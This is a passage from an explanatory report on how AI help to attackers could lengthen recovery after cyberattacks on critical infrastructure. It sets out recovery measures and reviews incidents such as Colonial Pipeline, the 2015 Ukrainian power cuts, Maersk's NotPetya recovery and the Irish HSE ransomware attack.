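# How much AI assistance could lengthen recovery from attacks on critical infrastructure

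## What counts as recovery after a cyberattack?

*Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) cites a common definition of critical infrastructure as the systems that keep a society steadily supplied with the goods and services it cannot do without. These include electricity, drinking water, hospital care and transport. A cyberattack can interrupt that flow, and the harm then depends heavily on how long the interruption lasts. Recovery is the work of restoring the service and making the operator's computers trustworthy again. Attackers now have AI to help them, and whether this will lengthen recovery depends on what counts as recovery, because a town can have its water back months before its water company is working normally.

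### The computers behind a service

An infrastructure operator, the company or public body that runs the service, depends on two kinds of computer system. Office IT (information technology) handles email, billing, staff rotas and records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and runs physical processes. NIST, the US standards agency, describes OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, and says it is found in every critical infrastructure. Controllers, small industrial computers that each run a piece of equipment, do much of the direct work. For example, a controller might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level. Staff can often do the same job by hand, which is called manual operation, but this takes more people and leaves less margin for error. The American Hospital Association (2026) described to its members an initiative in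 which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation before they need it.

An attack on office IT alone can stop a physical service. Chiu (2026), in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, reviewed the literature on ransomware in manufacturing and found that a plant can halt with most of its machines undamaged, because staff can no longer see what the plant is doing or schedule its work. Conversely, some OT can stay broken for weeks without any customer noticing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to identify the OT systems vital to each service, so that they know what to rebuild first.

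Ransomware is malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, while a wiper destroys the data, so paying cannot recover it. After either one, the operator needs a known-good backup, which is a copy of data, software or settings that someone has checked and that was out of the attacker's reach. The newest copy may not qualify, since the intruder may already have been inside when the operator made it. The operator also needs a trustworthy identity system, the central service that decides who may log in to which computers, because without one even the repair staff cannot log in safely. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that ransomware groups in 2025 were actively destroying their victims' ability to recover, which left the victims to pay or rebuild.

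### Four clocks

Accounts of cyberattacks often give a single figure for "recovery time". It can refer to any of four periods.

*Intrusion to discovery* runs from the attacker's entry until somebody notices. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and cases of North Koreans working under cover as IT staff. This period has usually ended by the time a service fails, but it still affects recovery because a longer stay means the last safe backup is older.

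*The service outage* is the time during which customers do not get the service, or get much less of it.

*Full recovery* means that the operator's systems are rebuilt, trusted and working normally. It tends to come well after the service returns. NIST notes that restoring a backup is sometimes enough, but that the work is usually more involved and the system comes back in stages. In factories, Chiu explains, a rebuilt server may be online before anyone can show that it is clean, that its settings are right or that it is safe to reconnect to the machinery.

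*The investigation* establishes how the intruder got in, what they touched and whether they have gone. It overlaps with the rebuild, since engineers need some of its answers before they can decide which machines and passwords to trust. It can also end without an answer, for example when the logs from the break-in have already been deleted. Mandiant found intruders who had stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that followed the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days.

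An invented case shows how much these periods can differ. A water company serves 40,000 homes. An intruder enters its office network on 1 March, and on 15 March ransomware locks the office computers. The staff cannot tell whether the pump controls are safe, so they shut the controls down at noon. The town's water tower supplies the homes until noon on 16 March, when it runs empty and every home loses water. Crews learn to run the pumps by hand and restore water to half the homes at noon on 18 March and to the other half at noon on 20 March. Engineers then spend the spring and early summer rebuilding and checking the computers, while the crews work extra shifts at the pumps.

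| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to discovery | 1 March, intruder enters | 15 March, computers lock | 14 days |
| Service outage | 16 March, tower runs dry | 20 March, all homes have water | 4 days |
| Time to full recovery | 15 March, computers lock | 13 July, last system passes its checks | 120 days |
| Investigation | 15 March, computers lock | 10 November, final report | 240 days |

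Residents would say that the company recovered in March, but its engineers would say July, with some reason, because in April the company still had little in reserve to deal with a burst main or a sick crew. But the four days matter most to the people who depend on the water.

### Lost service, and what delays the harm

The length of an outage leaves out how many people it affects. Engineers get round this by plotting the level of service against time. The line drops when the disruption hits and climbs as service returns, and the area between that line and the normal level is the service lost. In symbols, with D(t) for the service that customers would normally get at time t and S(t) for the service they actually get, the loss is

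L = ∫ [D(t) − S(t)] dt,

added up from the start of the disruption until normal service returns. For the water company this is simple arithmetic: 40,000 homes for two days plus 20,000 homes for two more, or 120,000 home-days without water. In a power system, megawatts lost over time become megawatt-hours. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), a study of power networks, interprets this area as a measure of "aggregate harm".

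A recovery curve can track the condition of physical assets or the quality of the service that people receive, and the choice matters a good deal. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) uses service quality, replacing the asset condition that an older earthquake measure tracked. The two can differ greatly. Hurricane Sandy caused more than eight million power outages in the north-eastern United States in 2012, yet Kwasinski (2016), in *Quantitative Model and Metrics of Electrical Grids' Resilience*, reports that the storm damaged fewer than 1% of infrastructure components inland. Similarly, after a cyberattack, most of the servers may be rebuilt while the service is still down.

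A single total also doesn't show how the loss was spread over time. *Resilient-By-Design* (2024), a paper on wireless networks, points out that two quite different recoveries can have the same total loss. If 10,000 homes had gone without water for twelve days, the loss would again have been 120,000 home-days. A household with a few days of bottled water would get through the four-day outage but be in serious trouble in the twelve-day one.

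That bottled water is a buffer, meaning something on the customer's side, or between the operator and the customer, that keeps people supplied for a while after the source fails. Kwasinski treats local storage as a layer that delays the spread of a failure from the power grid to whatever depends on it. The water tower did the same job in the invented case and saved 40,000 home-days. If the tower had held five days of water, no tap would have run dry and the attack would have caused no service outage, but the other three clocks would not have changed. The size of a buffer is often known in advance. NREL, a US energy laboratory, gives the example of a military base whose generators and stored fuel would last five days, or nine with solar panels and batteries. A hospital that loses its computers can fall back on paper records, a buffer with no fixed time limit, though staff work more slowly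 with them and the backlog of notes to type in later grows every day.

Because of buffers such as stored fuel or water, one more day of outage does not always do the same harm. The first days may affect customers very little, but each day after the buffer runs out can be much worse.

Businesses use backup plans as buffers, and Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, put these into a formula. They model a company that depends on an outside computing service, using three times: T, how long the service is down; U, how long the company takes to start its backup plan; and V, how much longer it needs to get back to normal after the service returns. If T is 10 days, U is 2 and V is 20, a company with no plan loses 10 full days of business during the outage. Its loss then shrinks steadily to nothing over the next 20 days, which adds another 10 days' worth, so half of the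 20-day total falls after the service is back. If a plan avoids 60% of the loss while it runs, the company loses 2 full days, then 8 days at 40%, then a tail that starts at 40%, for a total of 2 + 3.2 + 4 = 9.2 days' worth. The formula counts the same loss for every day of outage until the plan starts, so it leaves out the jump in harm when a physical buffer runs out.

### More outages or longer ones

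Total lost service can rise because outages happen more often or because each one lasts longer. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) measures these separately for electricity, publishing the average customer's number of interruptions per year and the average length of each. Multiplying the two gives the customer's total time without power. EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* lists 1.382 interruptions of 303.6 minutes each for New England in 2024, or 419.6 minutes in all, compared with 1.398 interruptions of 343.7 minutes each in 2023, or 480.5 minutes. Customers lost about 13% less time in 2024, almost entirely because the interruptions were shorter.

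The same table also gives 2024 figures that exclude "major events", which are mostly severe storms. Without them, there were 0.951 interruptions averaging 118 minutes each. The difference between the two sets of figures implies that major events caused about three in ten interruptions but nearly three-quarters of the lost minutes, and that those interruptions averaged roughly twelve hours.

What a country should spend money on depends on whether attacks are becoming more common or outages are lasting longer. If attacks become twice as common and each outage still lasts four days, recovery teams are doing as well as before and the country needs better prevention. If the number of attacks stays the same but each outage lasts eight days, it needs better backups, more spare equipment and more trained people. The total loss of service could be the same in both cases, but far more customers will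 have used up their buffers after eight days than after four.

More outages can also mean longer ones. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data* (2020) defines large events in a power network as those in which failures pile up before crews can repair them. Suppose that one specialist team takes ten days to restore one operator. If five operators are attacked at well-spaced times during a year, each waits ten days. If all five are attacked in the same week and the team restores them in turn, they wait about 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. The average wait triples to 30 days, although the number of attacks and the work at each site are the same. Surge capacity is the people and spare parts available when many operators need help at once, and these five operators wait longer because there is too little of it.

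### Three ways AI could lengthen recovery

AI uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. The comparison matters because an attacker who uses AI might have succeeded anyway. If a group would have stopped ten operators on its own and stops fourteen with AI, the uplift is four operators.

AI assistance that only adds outages would not change recovery times, but it could lengthen them in three ways. The first is through scale. If AI lets the same group attack many more operators at once, those operators compete for the same responders, as in the example of the single team. Spreading the extra attacks evenly over the year would lengthen recovery much less, so the timing of attacks matters as well as their number.

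Another is persistence, which means an intruder still has access after defenders have begun removing them. The harder an intruder is to find, the longer it takes before engineers can trust what they have rebuilt. Whether customers notice the delay depends on the operator. The invented water company could run its pumps by hand, so a hidden intruder would have delayed full recovery past 13 July without interrupting the water supply. A company that needed the suspect computers to run its pumps would have had to choose between a longer outage and the risk of switching those computers back on.

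The last is reinfection, the compromise of systems that had already been restored, which forces the operator to repeat part of the work. If the water company had found on day 60 that half of its rebuilt machines were compromised again, it would have lost about 30 days of work, and full recovery would have moved from day 120 to about day 150, or later if the engineers then decided to recheck the other half. It is hard to say how often this happens. Chiu looked for reinfection during recovery in public accounts of ransomware in manufacturing and found too little documentation to include it among the established ways recovery fails.

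## How long have past recoveries taken?

The fictional water company restored its water in four days but needed four months to restore its computers. Real operators have had similar gaps. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Power was back within six hours, but engineers were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. Other victims' recoveries have been quite different, and much of the difference seems to come from whether staff could provide the service without their computers.

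### Ukraine's power companies, 2015

The victims were three regional distribution companies, which deliver electricity to homes and businesses. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes what a US government team learned from interviewing staff and managers at six organisations in Ukraine. Intruders had got into all six, but they disrupted operations only at the three distribution companies, where they cut the power remotely. The attacks on the three companies came within about 30 minutes of each other. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself, so its account rests mainly on the interviews.

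The attack disconnected more than 50 substations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the companies restored power in six hours by taking their control systems offline and sending engineers to operate the substations by hand. Some customers waited less, because 30 substations at Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, were off for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity-industry security centre E-ISAC and the training institute SANS. Even if all 225,000 customers had waited the full six hours, the loss would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. Six hours is about half the average for New England's major-event interruptions in 2024.

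The Ukrainian companies had no plan for such an attack. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an update from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial systems, attributes their quick recovery to staff experience with manual operation. ICS-CERT added that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation, so a US utility could not count on recovering as quickly without a thorough plan.

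Full recovery was much slower and took more than two months. The attackers had wiped computers and damaged some equipment beyond repair, which ICS-CERT judged they did to hinder the restoration. Two months after the attack, the companies still could not switch their substations remotely, so engineers had to do it on site. E-ISAC and SANS rated the incident's effect on the Ukrainian power system as a whole as low, but thought that the companies would probably rate it high or critical.

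A year later, attackers struck a transmission station north of Kyiv and blacked out part of the city. The outage lasted about an hour, according to a *Wired* passage in OODA Loop's *Crash Override Malware Took Down Ukraine's Power Grid Last December*. This press figure is less well supported than the six hours for 2015.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the US Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office IT system. The control room ordered a halt, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, the company's chief executive, Blount (2021), told Congress that nobody yet knew how far the ransomware had spread, and that the company stopped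 the pipeline to keep it out of the OT.

A month later, investigators had found no evidence that the intruders ever reached the OT. Blount still defended the shutdown at a Senate hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), saying that even a 1% chance that the OT was compromised was reason enough to stop. Most of the outage was therefore the time the company needed to satisfy itself that restarting was safe. Colonial's backups were good, but checking them took days. It also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on 8 May for a key to unlock its data. The key worked, though imperfectly, and the pipeline stayed shut for four more days.

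Colonial Pipeline began its restart at about 5 p.m. on 12 May 2021, five days and eleven hours after the shutdown. The next afternoon, six and a half days after the shutdown, the company announced that fuel was flowing to all its markets. Sources disagree about when operations returned to normal. S&P Global (2021) gave the date as 13 May, while WBUR's *Pipeline Operator Says 'Normal Operations' Have Resumed* (2021) quoted a company announcement of 15 May. Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update* does not report fuel moving at normal levels until its 17 May bulletin, ten days after the shutdown.

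Fuel shortages continued after the pipeline restarted. Many drivers had bought fuel in a panic, and Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that nearly 16,000 filling stations ran dry. Tanks along the route had to be refilled, and on 18 May S&P Global still reported shortages in several southern areas. The online system shippers use to book space on the pipeline also failed for most of that day.

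Colonial ran part of its system by hand. It restarted some local lines within hours, and by 10 May it was also running a longer line from North Carolina to Maryland while stocks lasted. By the afternoon of 11 May, the company had delivered about 41 million gallons since the shutdown. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so it delivered roughly 9% of the usual amount over those four and a half days. Colonial gave priority to places that were running short or had no other supplier, so these deliveries probably prevented more harm than their volume suggests.

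The operations team also discussed running the whole pipeline by hand, but Blount told the senators that they expected to restart sooner by repairing the critical IT systems. He added that many of the people who had once run the pipeline manually had retired or were about to. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national effects of the outage (*PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*, Pipeline & Gas Journal). PHMSA based the allegation on inspections in 2020, before the attack, and proposed penalties of $986,400 for this and other alleged violations. Neither account shows how many days a better plan would have saved.

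Full recovery took more than a month. On 8 June Blount told the senators that seven finance systems, down since the morning of the attack, were coming back that week. Restoring everything takes "months and months and months", he said, and other victims had told Colonial that it could take years.

### Kyivstar, 2023

A mobile phone network is a harder test of recovery than a power grid because it has nothing like a substation that an engineer can work by hand. On 12 December 2023, an attack took down the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 24 million subscribers lost voice and data for two days. Headlines on Stockopedia, an investors' website, reported the chief executive's first assessment that the attack had "partially destroyed" the company's IT infrastructure and that restoring every service might take weeks.

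Most customers had service again well before that. Part of the fixed-line network was working by 8 p.m. on the day of the attack, according to a company statement in The Fast Mode's *VEON's Kyivstar Partially Restores Network After Suffering Major Cyberattack* (2023). The stock exchange Euronext lists timed announcements from VEON, Kyivstar's parent company. VEON announced the attack early in the afternoon of 12 December, the return of voice calls across Ukraine on the evening of 14 December and the return of mobile internet on the evening of 15 December. By those times, calls were out for a little over two days and mobile data for a little over three, so The Record's figure of two days fits calls better than data.

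Kyivstar restored mobile data in stages, beginning with the Ivano-Frankivsk region in the west. VEON said this was to avoid congestion, so the last customers to return waited partly because of network load, not remaining damage. Sorgho reports in *Ukraine's Kyivstar restores services after cyberattack, parent Veon says* that 99% of base stations in government-controlled territory were working the following week.

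Two days without service for 24 million people is 48 million subscriber-days. This is a far larger loss of service than the Ukrainian power cut of 2015, although losing a phone signal for a day is not the same as losing electricity. The attack also affected the air raid alert system in the Kyiv region. People who relied on their phones for warnings were in danger as soon as the outage began.

VEON estimated that compensating Kyivstar customers would reduce its 2024 revenue by about 3.6 billion hryvnias ($95 million), or roughly $4 per subscriber, according to Reuters' *Cyberattack on Ukraine's Kyivstar will cost parent Veon almost $100 million* (2024). Repairs, new equipment and consultants cost too little to matter to the company's 2023 results, which VEON explained by the short outage of critical services. VEON's *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the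 cyberattack* described the disruption as temporary. Customers had service again, but the company still expected the clean-up to continue for months.

### The State of Nevada, 2025

In late August 2025 ransomware struck Nevada's state government computers. According to the Nevada Governor's Office's *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025), officials closed state offices to visitors on 25 August and warned that websites and office phone lines might be slow or unavailable, but emergency calls still got through. In *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, which introduced the state's official review of the attack and its response, the governor's press secretary, Meny (2025), wrote that the state had restored statewide services within four weeks and recovered about 90% of the affected data without paying a ransom.

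Other accounts of the same recovery give very different figures. Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm that worked on the after-action report, published a customer story in which the "network disruption" lasted only two days. The Record, citing the after-action report, described 28 days of outages across more than 60 agencies, with government offices closed for several days. These accounts can all be true, because the network connecting the agencies may have been running after two days while some of the systems on it were still down. Residents noticed the network outage least, since someone who wanted a driving licence also needed the motor vehicle department's own system. The two-day figure also comes from a firm with an interest in the recovery looking quick.

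The state also kept some services running throughout and paid its employees on time. The 28 days are therefore the time until the last statewide service returned, and many residents would have waited much less.

The intruder had been inside since 14 May, more than three months before anyone noticed. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* quotes an expert who thought this was quicker than usual and put the typical time at seven to eight months. Mandiant's median detection time of 14 days for 2025 suggests it was slower than usual.

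Nevada's bill was modest. Outside contractors cost $1.3 million, which the state's insurance paid, and 4,212 hours of overtime cost about $211,000. Cameron Call, of the security company Blue Paladin, told the newspaper that the state "got lucky" and doubted that the total included the economic cost of being down for so long. The total covers the state's spending on recovery, so it excludes the time that residents lost.

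### A small British generator, 2026

The most recent case has the least public detail. A British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack, according to the *Sunday Telegraph*, which broke the story in late August. The Irish Times reported that the government confirmed only that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and that the wider energy system was never at risk. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, did not name the plant but said officials had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

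The four-day figure therefore comes from a newspaper's sources. Most later coverage repeats that account, as SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) pointed out. Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told SecurityWeek that the attacker was probably Iran, but that "probably" was not good enough. Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI, and the length of the outage is not evidence that they did, since Colonial Pipeline was down for longer in 2021.

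Experts disagreed on whether four days was slow. SecurityWeek's writer called it "simply too long" for critical infrastructure. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that it might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Neither view can be tested without knowing what the attackers damaged. No customers are known to have lost power, because the rest of the grid made up for the plant's lost output.

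### The durations side by side

In the table, "no figure" means that the accounts of the incident leave the time open.

| Incident | Service outage | Source | Full recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power distributors, 2015 | Up to 6 hours | Idaho National Laboratory | More than 2 months | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Kyiv transmission station, 2016 | About 1 hour | OODA Loop | No figure | – |
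| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 5.5 days to restart; 6.5 days until fuel reached all markets | Blount; Colonial Pipeline | More than 1 month | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | About 2 days for calls; about 3 days for mobile internet | Euronext | More than 1 month | The Record |
| State of Nevada, 2025 | Several days for offices; up to 28 days for the last services | The Record | 28 days, with about 10% of affected data not recovered | Meny |
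| British generator, 2026 | None known for customers; plant offline 4 days | The Irish Times | No figure | – |

Outages were shortest where the physical system was intact and people could operate it directly. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand long before anyone had repaired the computers, and Colonial did the same on a few of its lines. Services that consist of looking up and recording information have less to fall back on. A motor vehicle department can open its offices without its database but may be unable to renew licences, so its customers wait for the rebuild. This is why Nevada's services returned at almost the same time as its computers, while Ukraine's power returned months before its computers were repaired. Maersk, the shipping company, and the Irish health service also depended on rebuilding their computers after attacks in 2017 and 2021.

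Kyivstar does not fit a simple division into services that run by hand and services that run on data. Its network depends entirely on computers, yet calls were back in about two days, and 99% of its base stations were working the following week. One possible reason is that a phone company can restore basic calls before it has repaired its billing or customer records. A hospital or a benefits office cannot separate the service from the records so easily. If that is right, the better question for an operator is how few of its computer systems it needs to serve customers again. Colonial's recovery is consistent with this, since it restarted the pipeline with seven finance systems still down.

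Operators can run a facility manually only if its equipment still works. When attackers damaged equipment at Polish energy sites in December 2025, operators lost the ability to see and control those facilities, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. The 2015 attack in Ukraine did relatively little damage of that kind, which helps explain why recovery took six hours.

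### Which recoveries get written up

Six incidents are too few for an average, and they are not a random sample. A list of famous outages makes the typical attack look more disruptive than it is. An attack that stops a car maker or a payments company for weeks, as happened to Jaguar Land Rover and Change Healthcare, attracts official inquiries and heavy press coverage, while one that an operator contains in an afternoon may never become public. The interviews in Ukraine are a rare source on less disruptive cases. Intruders got into six organisations, and the three that kept working appear in hardly any account of the attack. The British plant's four-day disruption became known only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

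For full recovery, the bias is in the opposite direction, toward times that are too short. Reporters and investigators tend to lose interest once the service is back, so they often don't record when the rebuild ends. That is why the table has "more than" in three of its six rows and no figure in two others. Operators also have reasons to announce an early date. Colonial announced its return to "normal operations" more than three weeks before its chief executive described the finance systems that were still missing.

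Surveys of ransomware victims are a useful check on the famous cases because they can reach companies that nobody writes about. But security companies that sell products promising faster recovery pay for many of these surveys, and respondents decide for themselves what "recovered" means. A Colonial manager answering in June 2021 could truthfully have said five days, ten days or "not yet". A survey is more useful if it asks separately about the return of service and the end of the rebuild, and reports the full distribution of answers, since an average can hide a small group of victims who took months.

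Differences in preparation are another reason to be careful about applying one operator's recovery time to another. WaterISAC's *Ransomware Resilience* (2021), a note from the US water sector's security information centre, attributes effective recovery mostly to how well prepared the victim was, and adds that many victims are surprised by how long restoration takes. Nevada had response playbooks and supplier contracts in place before the attack. A small town's water company may have neither, and the more than 30 American community water utilities attacked in July 2026 are more like such a company than like a state government or a national phone operator.

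## What slows the rebuilding of computer systems?

A small town's water company and a national phone operator go through much the same steps to rebuild their computers. They find out what the attacker touched, isolate it, rebuild the identity system, restore data, reinstall machines, check that the result is safe, persuade partners to reconnect and work through the backlog. Some steps mainly need more workers, whom an operator can hire or borrow. Extra workers help much less with steps that depend on knowledge only a few people have, on how fast data can move, or on somebody trusting a system enough to approve its return.

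### Two attacks and a faulty update

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers on 27 June 2017 to a wiper called NotPetya. Adam Banks, its technology chief at the time, said the malware damaged 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, 2019).

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He estimated that the job would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported. Banks's timeline, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), seems to conflict with this. Maersk had built 2,000 laptops after nine days, but its global applications took two weeks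 and the remaining laptops took four. Banks later said that the business was not fully back online for three months. The ten-day figure probably covers only the core of the network.

The second case is Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. Ransomware hit it on 14 May 2021, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning, although emergency care continued. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that PwC wrote for the HSE's board, reports that the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications by 21 September, 130 days after the attack. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, compares those 130 days with an average of 70. The rebuild was slow even though the intruder was discovered relatively early, after 57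 days compared with an average of 207.

The third case was an accident rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Nobody had to look for an intruder, question whether passwords were safe, or replace stolen or damaged data, so the case gives a rough idea of what hands-on repair alone requires.

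### Finding out what happened

Missing information slows the investigation most. The HSE had no up-to-date register of its applications and no offline copies of its network diagrams. PwC found that staff spent significant time working out which applications existed, who owned them, which servers they ran on and, in some cases, what they were for. For some applications, only the supplier had this information. The HSE could not investigate the attack with its own tools because it did not collect logs centrally and the ransomware had locked the server that held its antivirus alerts. A contractor had to install monitoring software first. Similarly, Maersk's index to its backups was on an infected server, Banks said at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

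Investigation and repair can also interfere with each other. Paul Shaver of Mandiant said in Industrial Cyber's *Growing need to implement effective post-incident recovery strategies* that responders have to balance preserving evidence against restoring systems under pressure. In Ireland, staff restored or rebuilt some machines before the contractor's software reached them. Those machines were working sooner, but investigators could no longer tell whether the ransomware had locked them, so their count of more than 2,800 locked servers is probably too low. Investigators may have even less evidence from OT. Kai Thomsen of Dragos told Industrial Cyber that many operators can see little or nothing of what happens on their OT networks.

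Shutting systems down is quicker than deciding who may reconnect, which depends on trust. Hospitals began reporting failures to the HSE at 2.50 a.m., and by 10 a.m. it was switching off all its systems. Maersk's shutdown took six to eight hours. PwC judged that switching everything off was the HSE's most pragmatic choice, because its national network had few internal divisions. But the shutdown left every hospital waiting for central instructions. One hospital brought in an outside firm to review its own systems, and was providing critical radiotherapy again within the first week.

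### The identity system

Almost no other system can be rebuilt until the identity system is restored. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the NotPetya attack, said that the company took nine days to recover its identity system. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), he argued that companies should aim for 24 hours because they cannot repair anything else until that system is back.

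Maersk had lost both its main and its backup copies. One copy survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the local office's server offline during the attack. Staff removed the drive and the company jet collected it. Banks thought that having this copy saved as much as four weeks, so a step that took nine days could have taken about five weeks. Maersk had lacked a copy it could trust, and fetching one took hardly any labour.

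The HSE recovered its main identity system within days. It had no written plan for recovering from a large ransomware attack, but it did have written instructions for restoring this one system, which probably helped.

### Data and machines

Restoring data depends on having a clean copy and then on how fast that copy can move. Suppose that an operator has 500 terabytes of backups and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the copying takes

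500 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 400,000 seconds,

or about 4.6 days, if the connection runs at full speed throughout. More engineers would not shorten that.

Maersk's mainframes and main data storage escaped the wiper, so it could use its backups. But the ransomware had locked some of the HSE's online backups, and the HSE copied data to tape only from time to time. It was already restoring what it could when the attackers posted a working key on 20 May, although the Irish government had refused to pay. The HSE's contractor tested the key and built a more stable version of the unlocking tool. The HSE took 130 days even with this help, and PwC thought that without the key the recovery would probably have taken considerably longer and some data would have been lost for good.

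Labour matters most when staff must reinstall machines. Microsoft could unlock Maersk's PCs, but only one at a time, so Banks decided to rebuild them all from a new, clean setup. He thinks this saved eight to ten days. He had about 2,000 technology staff and said that Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 more people. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a Deloitte team of just over 130, so the larger figure may include many people who helped briefly in local offices. The work was the same on every machine, so sales and support staff could learn to do it. Distributing the setup then became a limit, because no shop had enough USB sticks to carry it to every office. Banks sent it over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, and people copied it onto sticks locally.

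The HSE had about 350 IT staff for more than 70,000 devices, and it could not find enough outside help for all its hospitals. Outside help alone would not have solved the problem. PwC found that the work depended heavily on a few individuals because much of what they knew was not written down, which made it harder to hand tasks to contractors. Hospitals relied on personal contacts in the central team to get work done. Managers were worried enough about burnout that they called in occupational health staff. Maersk could use thousands of newcomers because Banks had turned one large job into simple instructions, but nobody can do that for an application whose purpose is still unclear.

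Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure required labour and little else. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not download the fix on their own. Somebody usually had to start each one in a repair mode and delete a file, and many also needed a recovery key for an encrypted disk. If that took 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the Windows computers running its software were online again by 25 July, six days after the failure. Maersk's laptops took four weeks, partly because reinstalling a laptop takes longer than deleting a file and partly because Maersk spent days without an identity system.

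### Checks, partners and the backlog

Ten days after the attack, the HSE and its contractor issued requirements that every system had to meet before it could rejoin the network. They had designed the process during the crisis, and not all staff understood it straight away. At least one possibly compromised system went back on the network before anyone had cleared it. Reconnecting a system safely requires evidence that it can be trusted, and gathering that evidence takes people who know how the system should behave.

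An unlocked server is also some way from being a working application, as the HSE's progress figures show.

| Date in 2021 | Servers unlocked | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | About 47% | About 51% |
| 20 July | About 94% | About 86% |
| 17 August | 100% | About 95% |
| 21 September | 100% | About 99% |

The HSE had unlocked every server by mid-August but was still restoring applications five weeks later. PwC attributed part of the difficulty to links between systems that nobody had mapped beforehand.

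Checks on OT also have to rule out physical danger. Chiu, cited earlier on ransomware in manufacturing, recommends testing a restored system offline and then on an isolated network, and reconnecting it to a small part of the plant only after the operators approve. Control Global's *Preparedness smooths cyber-recovery* (2024) reports a conference talk in which speakers from the engineering company Honeywell said that OT recovery goes beyond restoring backups to re-establishing the production process, so engineers need to know how pieces of equipment depend on one another. If equipment is damaged, they may also have to wait for replacements.

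Partners then have to decide whether to trust the operator again. Maersk kept much of that trust by being open about the attack. Port authorities let its goods through for four weeks without customs clearance and accepted the paperwork afterwards, and Banks said that 95% of containers arrived on time. However, Snabe said that volumes fell by 20% during the ten days, and Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) described a couple of weeks of lower business in July. These accounts can both be true, because the on-time rate doesn't count containers that were never booked. In Ireland, the HSE had to settle terms for reconnecting whole organisations, some of them independent hospitals with their own IT teams, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide what.

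Clearing the backlog mostly takes labour, but often only people who know the work can do it. While their systems were down, Irish hospitals gave patients temporary record numbers and kept notes on paper. In December 2021, more than two months after the HSE had restored 99% of its applications, staff were still matching those notes to existing patient records. A backlog can also prolong the outage. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike failure, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the changes that had accumulated while it was down.

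### Why a faster step may save nothing

Operators do some of these steps one after another and others at the same time, so a step may add less time to the rebuild than it takes to complete. The shortest time in which the rebuild can finish is the length of its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

Consider an operator that needs 4 days to investigate and then 6 to rebuild its identity system. One team then spends 9 days on the servers while another spends 7 on the office machines. When both have finished, the checks take 5 days. The total is

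4 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 24 days.

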